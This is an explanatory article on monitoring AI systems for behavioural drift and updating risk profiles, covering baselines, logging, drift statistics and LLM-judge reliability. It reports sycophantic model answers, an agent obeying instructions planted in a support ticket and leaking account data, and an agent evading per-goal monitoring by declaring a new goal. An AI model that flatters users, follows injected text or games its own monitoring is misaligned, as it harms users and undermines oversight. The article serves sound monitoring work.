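# Detecting drift in AI system behaviour and using it to update risk profiles

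## Behavioural drift, risk profiles and the loop that joins them

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how an AI system responds to comparable requests. A request is one unit of use, such as a prompt and its answer, a loan application and its score, or a task that an agent carries out with its tool calls. Operators look for drift by comparing recent requests with a baseline, the record of behaviour they have already accepted. They use what they find to update the system's risk profile, the current record of what harm the system could do, how likely that harm is and which controls apply.

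In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) give a hypothetical example of what can happen when nobody makes the comparison. An organisation deploys a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness by searching a collection of documents and passing the results to a language model. The organisation assesses the system once, at launch. Three weeks later, its engineers rebuild the search index with updated documents, and the chatbot's hallucination rate on domain questions (the share of answers with false or unsupported statements) rises from 4% to 9%. Nobody reassesses the system. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", and Paul and Nandy argue that the rebuild doesn't qualify because the model's weights are unchanged.

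Paul and Nandy also report on a real advisory chatbot, which drew on 84,000 documents and answered 12,000 queries a day. Its hallucination rate on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1% over six weeks and three index rebuilds. Because the question set was fixed, a change in what users were asking cannot explain the rise. Paul and Nandy attribute it to the rebuilds. But the team had also edited its prompt templates three times over eight weeks, and the paper does not separate the two effects.

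### What counts as drift

If x is a request and y is the system's response, P(x) describes how often each kind of request arrives, and P(y|x) is the probability that the system gives response y to request x. We need a probability here because language models usually sample their words, so the same request can produce different responses. Input drift is a change in P(x), while behavioural drift is a lasting change in P(y|x).

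The two are easy to confuse in practice. If nine in ten questions to a bank's help desk are about accounts and the rest are about mortgages, the overall error rate is the average of the error rates for each kind of question, weighted by how often that kind arrives.

| Situation | Account questions: share, error rate | Mortgage questions: share, error rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90%, 2% | 10%, 10% | 2.8% |
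| Input drift | 60%, 2% | 40%, 10% | 5.2% |
| Behavioural drift | 90%, 2% | 10%, 34% | 5.2% |

A dashboard with only the last column would show the same jump in both cases. Under input drift, customers have started asking harder questions but the system answers each one as well as before, whereas under behavioural drift its mortgage answers have got worse. The definition requires comparable requests so that the two can be told apart.

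A bizarre answer to a single request can be a rare draw from an unchanged P(y|x). It may do real damage and deserve its own investigation, but it counts as drift only if the change persists.

Random variation is harder to rule out. Suppose the chatbot's hallucination rate holds steady at 4% and each answer is an independent draw. A batch of 500 answers will contain 20 hallucinations on average, and about 95% of batches will contain between 11 and 29. A batch with 26 is therefore only weak evidence that the rate has changed. If the rate rose to 9%, the average batch would contain 45. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists this variability among the barriers to monitoring. One workshop participant complained that practitioners ignore the uncertainty in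 their measurements.

Monitoring schemes have to define "lasting" and "comparable" precisely, because both leave room for judgement. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) computes a stability index over windows of 50 interactions (a window is a run of recent requests whose statistics are computed together). It declares drift when the index stays below a threshold for three windows in a row. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a governance framework for AI agents, keeps a separate baseline for each goal an agent pursues, so that a new assignment does not look like drift.

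Older predictive models can become wrong even when their behaviour stays the same. A credit model with frozen parameters always gives the same applicant the same score, so its P(y|x), where y is the model's response, cannot change. But if a recession makes that kind of applicant more likely to default, the score becomes wrong. Researchers call this concept drift, and they usually use y for the true outcome instead of the system's response. Detecting it directly requires labels, meaning trusted verdicts on whether outputs were correct.

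Drift can also be an improvement. A new version that answers better has still drifted from the baseline, and the old risk profile is no more accurate for it than for a version that answers worse.

### Where drift comes from

A new model version is the most obvious cause of behavioural drift. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and three days later it began to roll the update back. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes answers that validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

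Behaviour can also shift while the model stays the same. A generative system's output depends on its prompts, retrieved data and run-time context as well as on the model's parameters (Morgan, 2026). In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic traced a run of complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, to three changes in the software around its models. One was an edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to make answers less wordy. In combination with other prompt edits, the line hurt coding quality, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

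Another of the three changes made Claude lose context. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of this change, made on 26 March. It was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, and Claude began to seem "forgetful and repetitive". The remaining change was to the default amount of reasoning.

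Each change affected a different portion of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. At first, Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal evaluations did not reproduce the problem. According to InfoQ (2026), this was because staff were using different builds from the public, the bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality.

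Document stores and tools belong on the same list. The rebuilt index is one example, and an outside service that starts returning data in a new format would be another.

Agents that carry memory forward can change without anyone editing anything. Rath describes a compliance agent that starts storing intermediate results in its chat history instead of its memory tool, which clutters its context. In Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. That number reflects the simulation's assumptions, since Rath recorded no deployed agents. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) overstates the result when it says that Rath demonstrates measurable degradation.

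New users first change the distribution of inputs, P(x). They cause behavioural drift when the system learns from them through stored memories or retraining. They can alter the risk even if the system does not learn from them. A participant in the NIST workshops observed that whether a system's users are children, doctors or elderly people in care "changes the stakes".

Finally, someone may cause drift deliberately. Kaptein and colleagues describe a customer service agent that retrieves a support ticket with planted instructions, follows them and discloses account data. This is a single incident, but if an attacker got the same text into the agent's long-term memory or document store, it could affect every later request that drew on it, which would be drift.

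### Why a check on each request misses it

Many safeguards check one request at a time. For example, a filter scores an answer and blocks it if the score passes a limit. Such a filter keeps no record of earlier answers, so it cannot detect drift, which is a property of many answers taken together.

The hypothetical chatbot hallucinated in 4% of its answers before the rebuild, so a hallucination afterwards is nothing new. A single hallucination is 2.25 times as likely at the 9% rate as at the 4% rate, and a single sound answer is 0.95 times as likely. Neither is enough to show whether the rate has risen, even if the filter judges every answer correctly. Statistical tests that pool several hundred answers can show this. The filter's verdicts also become useful when they are counted. The number of blocks per thousand requests is a simple drift signal, which is a number computed from accumulated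 requests that grows as behaviour departs from the baseline.

Human spot checks have the same weakness if nobody combines the results across days. The team that ran the real advisory chatbot sampled 50 of its 12,000 daily answers. If that sample resembled the 500 test questions, it contained an average of 1.6 hallucinations a day before the rebuilds and about 3.6 after them. A reviewer who looked at each day's sample separately would probably not have noticed the increase.

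Sometimes behaviour drifts even though no single request contains a fault. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo independently audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from research-first to edit-first behaviour, changing code sooner and investigating it less beforehand. An early edit breaks no rule, and the pattern appears only across sessions. Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms match closely.

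A check that follows an agent through a whole task can detect more, but it covers only that task. Kaptein and colleagues propose scoring each action in light of all previous steps, which would catch an agent that reads confidential data and then emails an outsider. They acknowledge that an agent can still drift while every step scores below the limit. Lowering the limit is a poor solution because it also blocks acceptable actions. They suggest tracking the distribution of scores over repeated runs, which requires a baseline and a criterion for when a departure from it matters. They call connecting the step-by-step check to this long-run monitoring "an open design problem".

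### Risk profiles and risk tiers

A drift signal shows that a system's behaviour has changed. How much the change matters depends on what the system is for and who relies on it, which the risk profile records.

A risk profile identifies a system and assesses the harm it could do. For identification, Kaptein and colleagues propose that every agent carry a record of its purpose, risk classification, owner and tools, along with a cryptographic hash of its definition, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the definition does. For assessing harm, banks have a settled vocabulary, and the current version is in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A model's inherent risk comes from its assumptions, its complexity and the quality of its data. Its materiality comes from its purpose and its exposure, which is how much business depends on its output. Overall risk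 is inherent risk considered in the context of materiality, and models of higher materiality warrant more rigorous oversight.

For the real advisory chatbot, the likelihood of harm changed while purpose and exposure stayed the same. If ordinary queries fail as often as the test questions did, then at 12,000 queries a day a hallucination rate of 3.2% means about 380 hallucinated answers daily, and a rate of 7.1% means about 850. The team never updated the system's factsheet.

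Operators with many systems rarely want to negotiate controls for each one, so they sort the systems into risk tiers. Each tier fixes a set of governance requirements, which are conditions on operation such as human approval, logging, a permission limit or a repeated test. Wang and colleagues score an agent from 0 to 3 on twelve capabilities, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much the agent retains between sessions). They divide the total by 36 to get an index between 0 and 1, which they split into four tiers at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. An example of a requirement is "Tier 2 agents cannot execute shell commands without approval".

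This index is limited because it measures only what an agent can do. A trading agent that becomes reckless without gaining any new capability keeps its old score and tier. Wang and colleagues therefore treat drift as a separate risk factor, which can add restrictions to those the tier already imposes.

### The loop

Their trading agent illustrates the whole cycle. The operator records the agent's plans, tool calls and trades, and compares them with the baseline for the same stated goal, "portfolio optimization". The agent's position sizes persistently depart from that baseline, which triggers a drift signal. The operator adds the deviation to the risk profile as a new risk factor, though no single trade has violated a policy. The operator also tightens the requirements, with closer monitoring immediately and limits on position size until a person has reviewed the case. Then the operator measures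 again to learn whether position sizes have returned to the accepted range, whether the limits are merely hiding the change, or whether the new behaviour is legitimate and should become part of the baseline.

In the hypothetical chatbot example, the cycle never began because only a system change that counted as substantial could have triggered a reassessment.

Evidence that the full cycle works is thin. Wang and colleagues tested their framework on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, using agent traces generated by a language model. Morgan proposes a similar cycle, in which stress tests follow the signal to decide whether the change is an improvement or a risk, but has not tried it on a deployed system. The NIST workshops suggest that practice lags behind both designs. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift as a barrier, and setting baselines and deviation thresholds as a gap. Participants also said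 it was often unclear what anyone planned to do after an anomaly was found. Better statistics alone will not solve this last problem, because it concerns the link between the signal and the risk profile.

### Ancestry

The ideas come from three older practices: industrial quality control, concept drift research and bank model governance. In the 1920s the physicist Walter Shewhart devised the control chart for factories that made telephone equipment. Inspectors plotted measurements from successive samples and looked for a cause when a point fell outside the range that chance would explain. Concept drift research later applied similar reasoning to predictive models such as spam and fraud filters, which make more errors as conditions diverge from those in their training data. Banks tied monitoring to governance, and in 1997 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued examination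 guidance for credit-scoring models. Three agencies rescinded that guidance in April 2026, along with their general model-risk guidance of 2011, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The replacement from the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies describes ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

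## What is recorded from each request and how a baseline is built

A bank monitoring a credit model has one score per application to track, but an agent handling a single request may draw up a plan, read its memory, call several tools and ask a person for approval. An operator has to turn all of that activity into numbers before comparing this month's behaviour with last month's. Each step of the conversion can introduce changes in the numbers that have nothing to do with the agent.

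### Logging events

In the MI9 framework, Wang and colleagues sort an agent's activity into three classes of event. Organisations can add their own event types to each class.

| Event class | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Internal reasoning and changes of state | plan.start, goal.set, memory.read |
| Action | Operations on the outside world | tool.invoke, api.call, auth.request |
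| Coordination | Exchanges with other agents and with people | agent.msg.send, subagent.spawn, human.escalate |

Each event also includes the agent's identity, its risk tier and the policy context. Suppose an investment agent reads its memory, revises its goal and then calls a trading tool. The MI9 log would record these steps in order as memory.read, goal.set and tool.invoke, so an operator could count how often the agent revises its goal before it trades. A conventional log of network requests and database queries would contain only the last step.

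How much of this an operator can collect depends on the agent's framework, the software it runs on. MI9 relies on adapters, small programs that translate each framework's events into the common format. Frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI notify outside code as the agent works, while OpenAI's development kit mainly exposes actions. Even for LangChain, the paper's appendix lists only "limited cognitive events". If an operator moved an agent to another framework, the number of logged planning events could drop sharply even if the agent planned as much as before.

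Formats also differ between designs. *AgentTrace* (2026) divides its records into cognitive, operational and contextual ones, so a count in one format may have no exact counterpart in another. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes mapping each source's records onto a predefined format as a common strategy. One system in the survey uses a language model to help with the mapping but also keeps the raw events, which lets the operator rebuild the old counts if the mapping changes. Another system, Watson, reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. These records are estimates, and they can shift because the reconstruction has changed.

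### Turning events into measures

The simplest measures are counts. If an agent's last 100 tool calls were 70 balance checks, 20 transfers and 10 account changes, its tool-use distribution is 70%, 20% and 10%.

Action counts don't record the order of the actions. A coding agent that used to read, search, edit and test may start to edit, read, search and test. Its counts are the same, but it now changes code before looking at it, much like the shift Stella Laurenzo found in Claude Code sessions. The Levenshtein distance measures this difference as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Here the distance is two, because deleting the early edit and inserting one after the search turns the new sequence back into the old one.

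The operator converts counts of refusals and policy violations into rates, which need a suitable denominator. If an agent starts making twice as many tool calls per task, it will commit more violations per task even if each call is as safe as before. The operator also needs a fixed rule for what counts as a refusal, because changing the rule can change the rate even when the system's behaviour stays the same.

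Output length is easy to record, usually in tokens, the word fragments that language models process and generate. Rath tracks it with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. This coefficient would not change if every answer doubled in length, because the standard deviation and the mean would both double. An operator who wants to detect wordier answers should therefore track the mean as well.

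None of these measures captures meaning, so operators also use text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a trained model computes from a text. If we treat each list as an arrow in space, texts with similar meanings tend to have arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two arrows' directions are. It is the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of the arrows' lengths, and it equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Rath uses cosine similarity to compare an agent's outputs for equivalent inputs in different windows.

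Embeddings register a change of topic better than a small but important difference in meaning. For example, "the loan is approved" and "the loan is not approved" can have very similar embeddings. Rath suggests that embeddings are less sensitive than human judgement to subtle shifts in meaning. Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so an operator who switches embedding models has to recompute the baseline from stored texts.

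Human overrides, where a person corrects or reverses the system, are perhaps the most direct sign of trouble. Rath calls the rate of human intervention "the ultimate drift indicator". But this rate depends on the reviewers as well as the system. If they come to trust an agent and check it less carefully, overrides will fall while its errors continue.

For older predictive models, the natural measures are error rates, often calculated separately for different groups of people. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) uses a hospital triage system as an example. It breaks fairness into parts such as equal error rates, then sets a limit on the gap between any two groups' false-negative rates. A false negative here is an urgent patient whom the system classed as not urgent. An operator can track the gap over time, but only with labels that show which patients really were urgent.

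### A baseline for each goal

Wang and colleagues' MI9 stores a separate baseline for each goal, which records how often the agent produces each type of event, which tools it uses and what its sequences look like. In one of their examples, a compliance agent raises fewer alerts while its goal is still "monitor trading thresholds". This departs from the baseline for that goal, even if the same alert rate would be normal for an agent that writes summaries.

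Separate baselines would create a loophole if an agent could switch between them just by declaring a new goal. A trading agent whose positions had become reckless could declare a new goal, and there would be no earlier record to compare its behaviour with. An attacker who could alter the agent's stated goal could exploit the same loophole. MI9 therefore checks a declared change of goal against the agent's behaviour and outside context. It adopts a new baseline only when the change fits a consistent pattern of behaviour, and it keeps monitoring for manipulation in the meantime.

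Behaviour alone can't settle the question, because a reckless agent that declares a reckless goal is behaving consistently with that goal. The answer has to depend mostly on outside context, such as an instruction from the agent's owner. Wang and colleagues give no rule for what context is sufficient, but MI9's permission system by default blocks any change of goal that would move the agent into a higher risk tier.

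### Starting with too little data

Every split leaves less data for each baseline. A new agent, a new goal or a rare type of customer has little or no history, which engineers call the cold-start problem. Small baselines can easily mislead. If a system violates a policy in 5% of requests, a baseline of 20 requests has a 36% chance of containing no violations. The next violation would then look like new behaviour.

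MI9 starts with the baseline of a similar goal if there is one. Otherwise it uses conservative thresholds and refines them as data accumulate. While there is too little data for either approach, it falls back on general anomaly detection, which looks for unusual behaviour regardless of the goal.

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, give a formula for borrowing from the whole population. Their system, RiskGate, groups requests by tool and customer tier. For each kind of outcome, the group's baseline is a weighted average:

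baseline share = λ × (share in the group) + (1 − λ) × (share in the population)

λ = N / (N + κ)

N is the number of requests observed from the group, and κ (kappa) is a constant that controls how quickly the group's own record gains weight as N grows. For a group with 250 requests and κ = 500, λ is 250/(250 + 500), or one third. If RiskGate had blocked 9% of that group's transactions and 3% of transactions overall, the group's baseline would be one third of 9% plus two thirds of 3%, or 5%. At 500 requests the two records would have equal weight, and at 4,500 the group's own record would have a weight of 0.9.

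Marín and Chaudhary set κ to 500 for transaction outcomes and 300 for tool calls. Each value is between 1.5 and 2 times the length of the corresponding window. They call these values heuristic defaults and recommend that operators tune them on their own traffic. They report no measured detection or false-alarm rates for the system.

Pooling steadies the baselines of small groups, but it also makes unusual groups look more typical than they are. Suppose the group in the example always has 9% of its transactions blocked, and the operator freezes its baseline at 5%. The next 300 transactions will include 27 blocked ones on average, compared with 15 at the baseline rate. That difference is about three standard deviations, enough to trigger many alarm rules even though nothing has changed. A real fall from 9% to 5% could also go undetected, because the new rate would match the baseline.

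Pooling also doesn't help with an event that has never occurred in any group. RiskGate handles this by adding a small artificial count to every category. In one worked example, adding one to each count turns 70, 20 and 10 calls to three types of tool into a baseline of 68.9%, 20.4% and 10.7%. A listed tool with no calls would get a small probability instead of zero, so its first use would count as surprising but not impossible.

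### The Agent Stability Index

An operator with a dozen measures may want a single number. Rath combines twelve measures into the Agent Stability Index.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of output embeddings; stability of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of calls; values passed to each tool |
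| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement; messages needed to hand over a task; adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in output length; new types of error; rate of human intervention |

Rath rescales each measure so that 1 means perfect stability and 0 means none, averages the three measures in each group, and takes a weighted sum of the averages. The first 20 interactions of a workflow form its baseline. The alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three 50-interaction windows in a row.

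This procedure makes the first 20 interactions the baseline without requiring anyone to approve them. If an agent is faulty from the start, its later faults will look like stable behaviour.

Averaging can also hide severe changes. If the human-intervention measure fell from 1 to 0 and the other eleven stayed perfect, the index would drop only to about 0.93. If all three tool-use measures fell to 0, it would be exactly 0.75, still not below the threshold. Real measures would rarely all be perfect, so the index would usually start closer to the threshold, but an operator using it should still set alarms on its components.

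The 847 workflows in Rath's simulation covered enterprise automation, financial analysis and compliance monitoring. The simulated agents were modelled on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The median onset of 73 interactions is when the index fell below 0.85, not how long the alarm took to detect drift. The early readings are also hard to interpret because their windows can overlap the baseline. A quarter of the onsets came by interaction 52, and a full window ending there would still include 18 of the 20 baseline interactions.

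In the simulation, agents succeeded at 87.3% of tasks when the index was above 0.85 and at 50.6% when it was below 0.70. Human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task. The intervention rate is one of the twelve measures in the index, so workflows with more interventions would tend to have a lower index by definition. The fall in task success depends on how the simulation connects drift to failure, and Rath derived the correctness labels from the simulation's own task specifications. Marín and Chaudhary present the 73-interaction median under the heading "Anchoring to observed data", but they mention in the same paragraph that Rath simulated the workflows.

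### LLM judges as measuring instruments

Some properties cannot be measured by counting events. Someone has to read an answer to decide whether it is accurate or manipulative, and few organisations can pay people to read 12,000 answers a day. Many therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's outputs.

A judge can make mistakes and still be useful for detecting drift, provided its error rates stay constant. Suppose a judge catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. When the real advisory chatbot's hallucination rate was 3.2%, this judge would have flagged 0.80 × 3.2% + 0.05 × 96.8% = 7.4% of answers. When the rate reached 7.1%, it would have flagged 10.3%. Both figures are too high, but the rise is still visible. Suppose instead that the chatbot stays at 3.2% and the judge begins to flag 8% of sound answers. The judge again flags 10.3%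 of answers, and nothing on the dashboard distinguishes this case from real drift.

Small models can be very unreliable judges. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters as judges for GOVLLM, an open-source compliance monitor. Each model answered four yes-or-no questions about each of 49 annotated cases, which covered five criteria, including privacy and transparency. Random guessing would agree with the annotations 50% of the time. Averaged over three orderings of the questions, the models' agreement ranged from 51.5% for Mistral 7B to 69.1% for Phi-4-mini.

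When the questions were reordered, Phi-4-mini lost 25 percentage points on privacy and Gemma 3 4B lost the same on transparency. Across all five criteria, the largest loss was 11.2 points. Each criterion has only nine or ten cases, and Dussert puts the margin of error for one criterion at about ±15 points, or nearer ±30 after accounting for correlation between answers about the same case. The experiment is good evidence that small judges can be sensitive to question order, but it has too few cases to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

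Mistral 7B was the worst judge, but its agreement was the same in every order, so it would have looked like the best on a test of stability alone. Reading its explanations would not have exposed the problem either, because they clearly supported its scores 92.7% of the time on a separate set of prompts.

Stronger judges do much better on some tasks. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgements. Their main measure is Cohen's kappa, which has no connection with the κ in RiskGate:

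Cohen's kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means a judge agrees with the labels no more often than by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875 and GPT-4o scored 0.309. On MT-Bench, where human experts compared pairs of answers, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 0.511.

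Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between that kappa of 0.511 and the same model's raw agreement of 84.9% to chance, but chance explains only part of it. With chance agreement of about one third, as they assume, raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. The raw figure also leaves out the pairs that people scored as ties, which probably explains most of the rest. An operator who reads "85% agreement" should ask which cases the figure excludes and how much agreement chance would produce.

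The study also separates repeatability from accuracy. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest of any judge in the study. But when it saw every pair of answers in both orders, its choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions, compared with 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6. All 21 judges showed little preference for longer answers, which is reassuring for drift monitoring because a system could otherwise raise its scores by becoming wordier. Norman and colleagues tested this with one set of instructions to the judges and suppressed the built-in reasoning of the models that had it.

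Specific scoring criteria may help LLM judges agree with human experts. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for agents that respond to cyberattacks, LLM judges scored the agents' work against a detailed rubric, and a security expert graded a sample without seeing the judges' scores. Agreement was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.94 (weighted kappa measures agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones). Only one expert graded the sample, so the comparison can't show how much experts differ among themselves.

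### When the judge changes

Changing the judge can change scores more than rerunning the same judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeated runs of the same judge agreed 86% of the time at a setting that allows considerable randomness, while different judges agreed 76% of the time.

Even a new version of the same model can score the same work differently. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 gave scores about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did. Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals, although it wrote a specific rationale for each one. It could still tell good work from bad on a set of code reviews.

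The remedy depends on how the scores have changed. If every score has moved by a similar amount, the operator can recalibrate. If the new judge ranks outputs differently, adjusting the old scores will not reproduce its ranking, and the operator has to score the old outputs again. If the new judge gives almost every output the same score, the operator should not use it for that task. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on fixed examples to find out which case applies. They set the audit's thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the audit gave the matching diagnosis on two later model changes. To follow this advice, an operator has to keep the original outputs and record the judge's version, prompt and settings with every score.

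Providers sometimes update a model without notice, so the operator may not know that an audit is due. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing anchors, which are fixed examples with human labels, into the stream of live requests. The current judge rescores them at regular intervals. Because the examples and labels stay the same, a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge. If the anchor alarm comes before the main quality alarm, or within a set number of requests after it, the method attributes the drift to the judge.

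Li tested the method on two datasets, not on live traffic. When Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected judge drift in all 60 runs of the main experiment. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which lowered scores enough to disturb the main monitor, the method attributed the change correctly in 110 of 120 runs. It does not try to separate simultaneous changes. If the judge and the monitored system drift together, it reports judge drift, so the operator has to check the system again after correcting the judge.

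*PromptOps* (2026) describes another problem that anchors miss, in which an unchanged judge agrees with people less often because the cases have changed. For example, if a judge is accurate on account questions but poor on mortgage questions, its overall accuracy falls as customers ask more about mortgages. Its scores on a fixed set of anchors stay the same, so only fresh human labels can reveal the drop.

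*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly check of an LLM judge against human labels. People label about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer catalogue items, where drift is most likely. The team compares the judge and each human rater with the majority label. If the judge's agreement is more than two standard deviations below the average rater's, the team retunes the judge and reviews its new scoring rubric before using it. The threshold is therefore stricter when raters perform alike. Because a new rubric can change the scores, the operator needs to score some of the baseline with it before comparing later results with earlier ones.

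## Comparing recent behaviour with the baseline

Suppose the baseline for a bank's agent is 70% balance checks, 20% transfers and 10% account changes. In its latest window of 200 tool calls, the shares are 55%, 30% and 15%. The operator needs to know whether an unchanged agent could easily have produced this window by chance. The right statistic depends on whether the data are categories, numbers or texts. The operator also has to set a threshold, and setting it badly can do more damage than choosing the wrong statistic.

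### Counts in categories

The chi-squared statistic compares the count in each category with the count that the baseline predicts:

chi-squared = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

| Tool | Expected | Observed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance check | 140 | 110 | 6.4 |
| Transfer | 40 | 60 | 10.0 |
| Account change | 20 | 30 | 5.0 |

The contributions add up to 21.4. If the agent has not changed and its calls are independent of one another, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of categories, because the last share follows from the others). The chance of a value of x or more is then e^(−x/2), or about 1 in 45,000 for 21.4. The approximation is poor when expected counts are below about five, as they would be for a tool the agent rarely uses.

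This is strong evidence that the mix of calls has changed, but the cause could be input drift, such as customers asking for more transfers. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about credit scoring. A stability measure can show that a distribution has moved, but people still have to investigate the cause.

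The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence comes from information theory. If p is a category's share of the window and q is its share of the baseline, then

KL = sum of p × log₂(p / q)

For the example, the KL divergence is −0.191 + 0.175 + 0.088, or 0.072 bits. The operator would need that many extra bits per call, on average, to record the window with a code designed for the baseline. KL is asymmetric, and swapping the window and the baseline gives 0.068 bits. KL is infinite if the window contains a tool whose baseline share is zero, which is one reason RiskGate, Marín and Chaudhary's monitoring system, adds a small artificial count to every category.

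Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = sum of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

In the example, PSI is 0.036 + 0.041 + 0.020 = 0.097. PSI is the sum of the two KL divergences, one in each direction, measured with natural logarithms. It becomes infinite if a category is empty in either the baseline or the recent data, and a very small category can account for most of it, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) points out. A tool whose share rose from 0.1% to 2% of calls would add 0.057, more than half the example's total.

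The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinities by averaging the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, here 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. The divergence cannot exceed 1 bit, and in the example it is 0.017 bits. Wang and colleagues use it in MI9 to compare the frequency and order of an agent's events with the baseline for the same goal. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* warns that the upper limit makes it less sensitive than PSI.

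For modest shifts, the measures differ mostly in scale. In natural-log units, twice the KL divergence is 0.100, PSI is 0.097, eight times the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.096, and chi-squared divided by the number of calls is 0.107. The four measures rise and fall almost together, so an operator who calibrates a threshold for each will flag nearly the same windows with any of them.

### Measurements on a scale

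Response times, answer lengths and classifier scores are numbers, and sorting them into a few categories loses information. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic uses every value. It is the largest gap, at any value, between the share of the window at or below that value and the share of the baseline at or below it. It can therefore respond to a change in the average, the spread or the shape of the distribution.

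*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to models that score text for safety. Its monitor compares a sliding window of recent scores with a frozen set of reference scores. If the reference set were also updated as scores came in, a slow drift could shift both sets and leave little difference between them.

KS doesn't suit unordered categories because its result depends on the order in which they are listed. If the operator lists the agent's tools as balance checks, transfers and account changes, the largest gap is 0.15. If transfers come first, it is 0.10 for the same data.

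MI9 uses a different test, the Mann-Whitney U test, for continuous measures such as response time and resource consumption. The test pairs every value in the window with every value in the baseline and counts how often the window's value is larger. If nothing has changed, this should happen in about half of the pairs. The test is good at detecting a general slowdown, and a single extreme response time has little effect on it, but it can miss a change in spread. If the baseline times are 4, 5 and 6 seconds and the recent times are 1, 5 and 9 seconds, the recent time is larger in half of the pairs (counting ties as half), even though the service has become far less predictable. With enough data, KS would detect this change.

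### Fixed cutoffs

An unchanged agent would almost never produce a window like the example, yet the window counts as stable under the usual banking rule because its PSI of 0.097 is just below 0.10. The rule comes from a 1994 book by Lewis, who also coined the term PSI. Under this rule, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 needs investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean that the bank has to rebuild its model.

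The rule goes wrong because it ignores the number of calls in the window. If the agent had made only 20 calls in the same proportions (11, 6 and 3), PSI would still be 0.097, but chi-squared would be only 2.1, which an unchanged agent would match or exceed 34% of the time. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) uses a known result to account for sample size. If nothing has changed, the number of observations multiplied by PSI approximately follows the same chi-squared distribution as before. For three categories and a 5% false-alarm rate, the cutoff should therefore be about 0.30 for 20 calls, 0.030 for 200 and 0.003 for 2,000.

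They also simulated a million datasets for each of several sample sizes and counted how often PSI reached 0.25. In the "moderate shift" columns, the true PSI was 0.1.

| Sample size | No change, 5 categories | No change, 10 categories | Moderate shift, 5 categories | Moderate shift, 10 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 200 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
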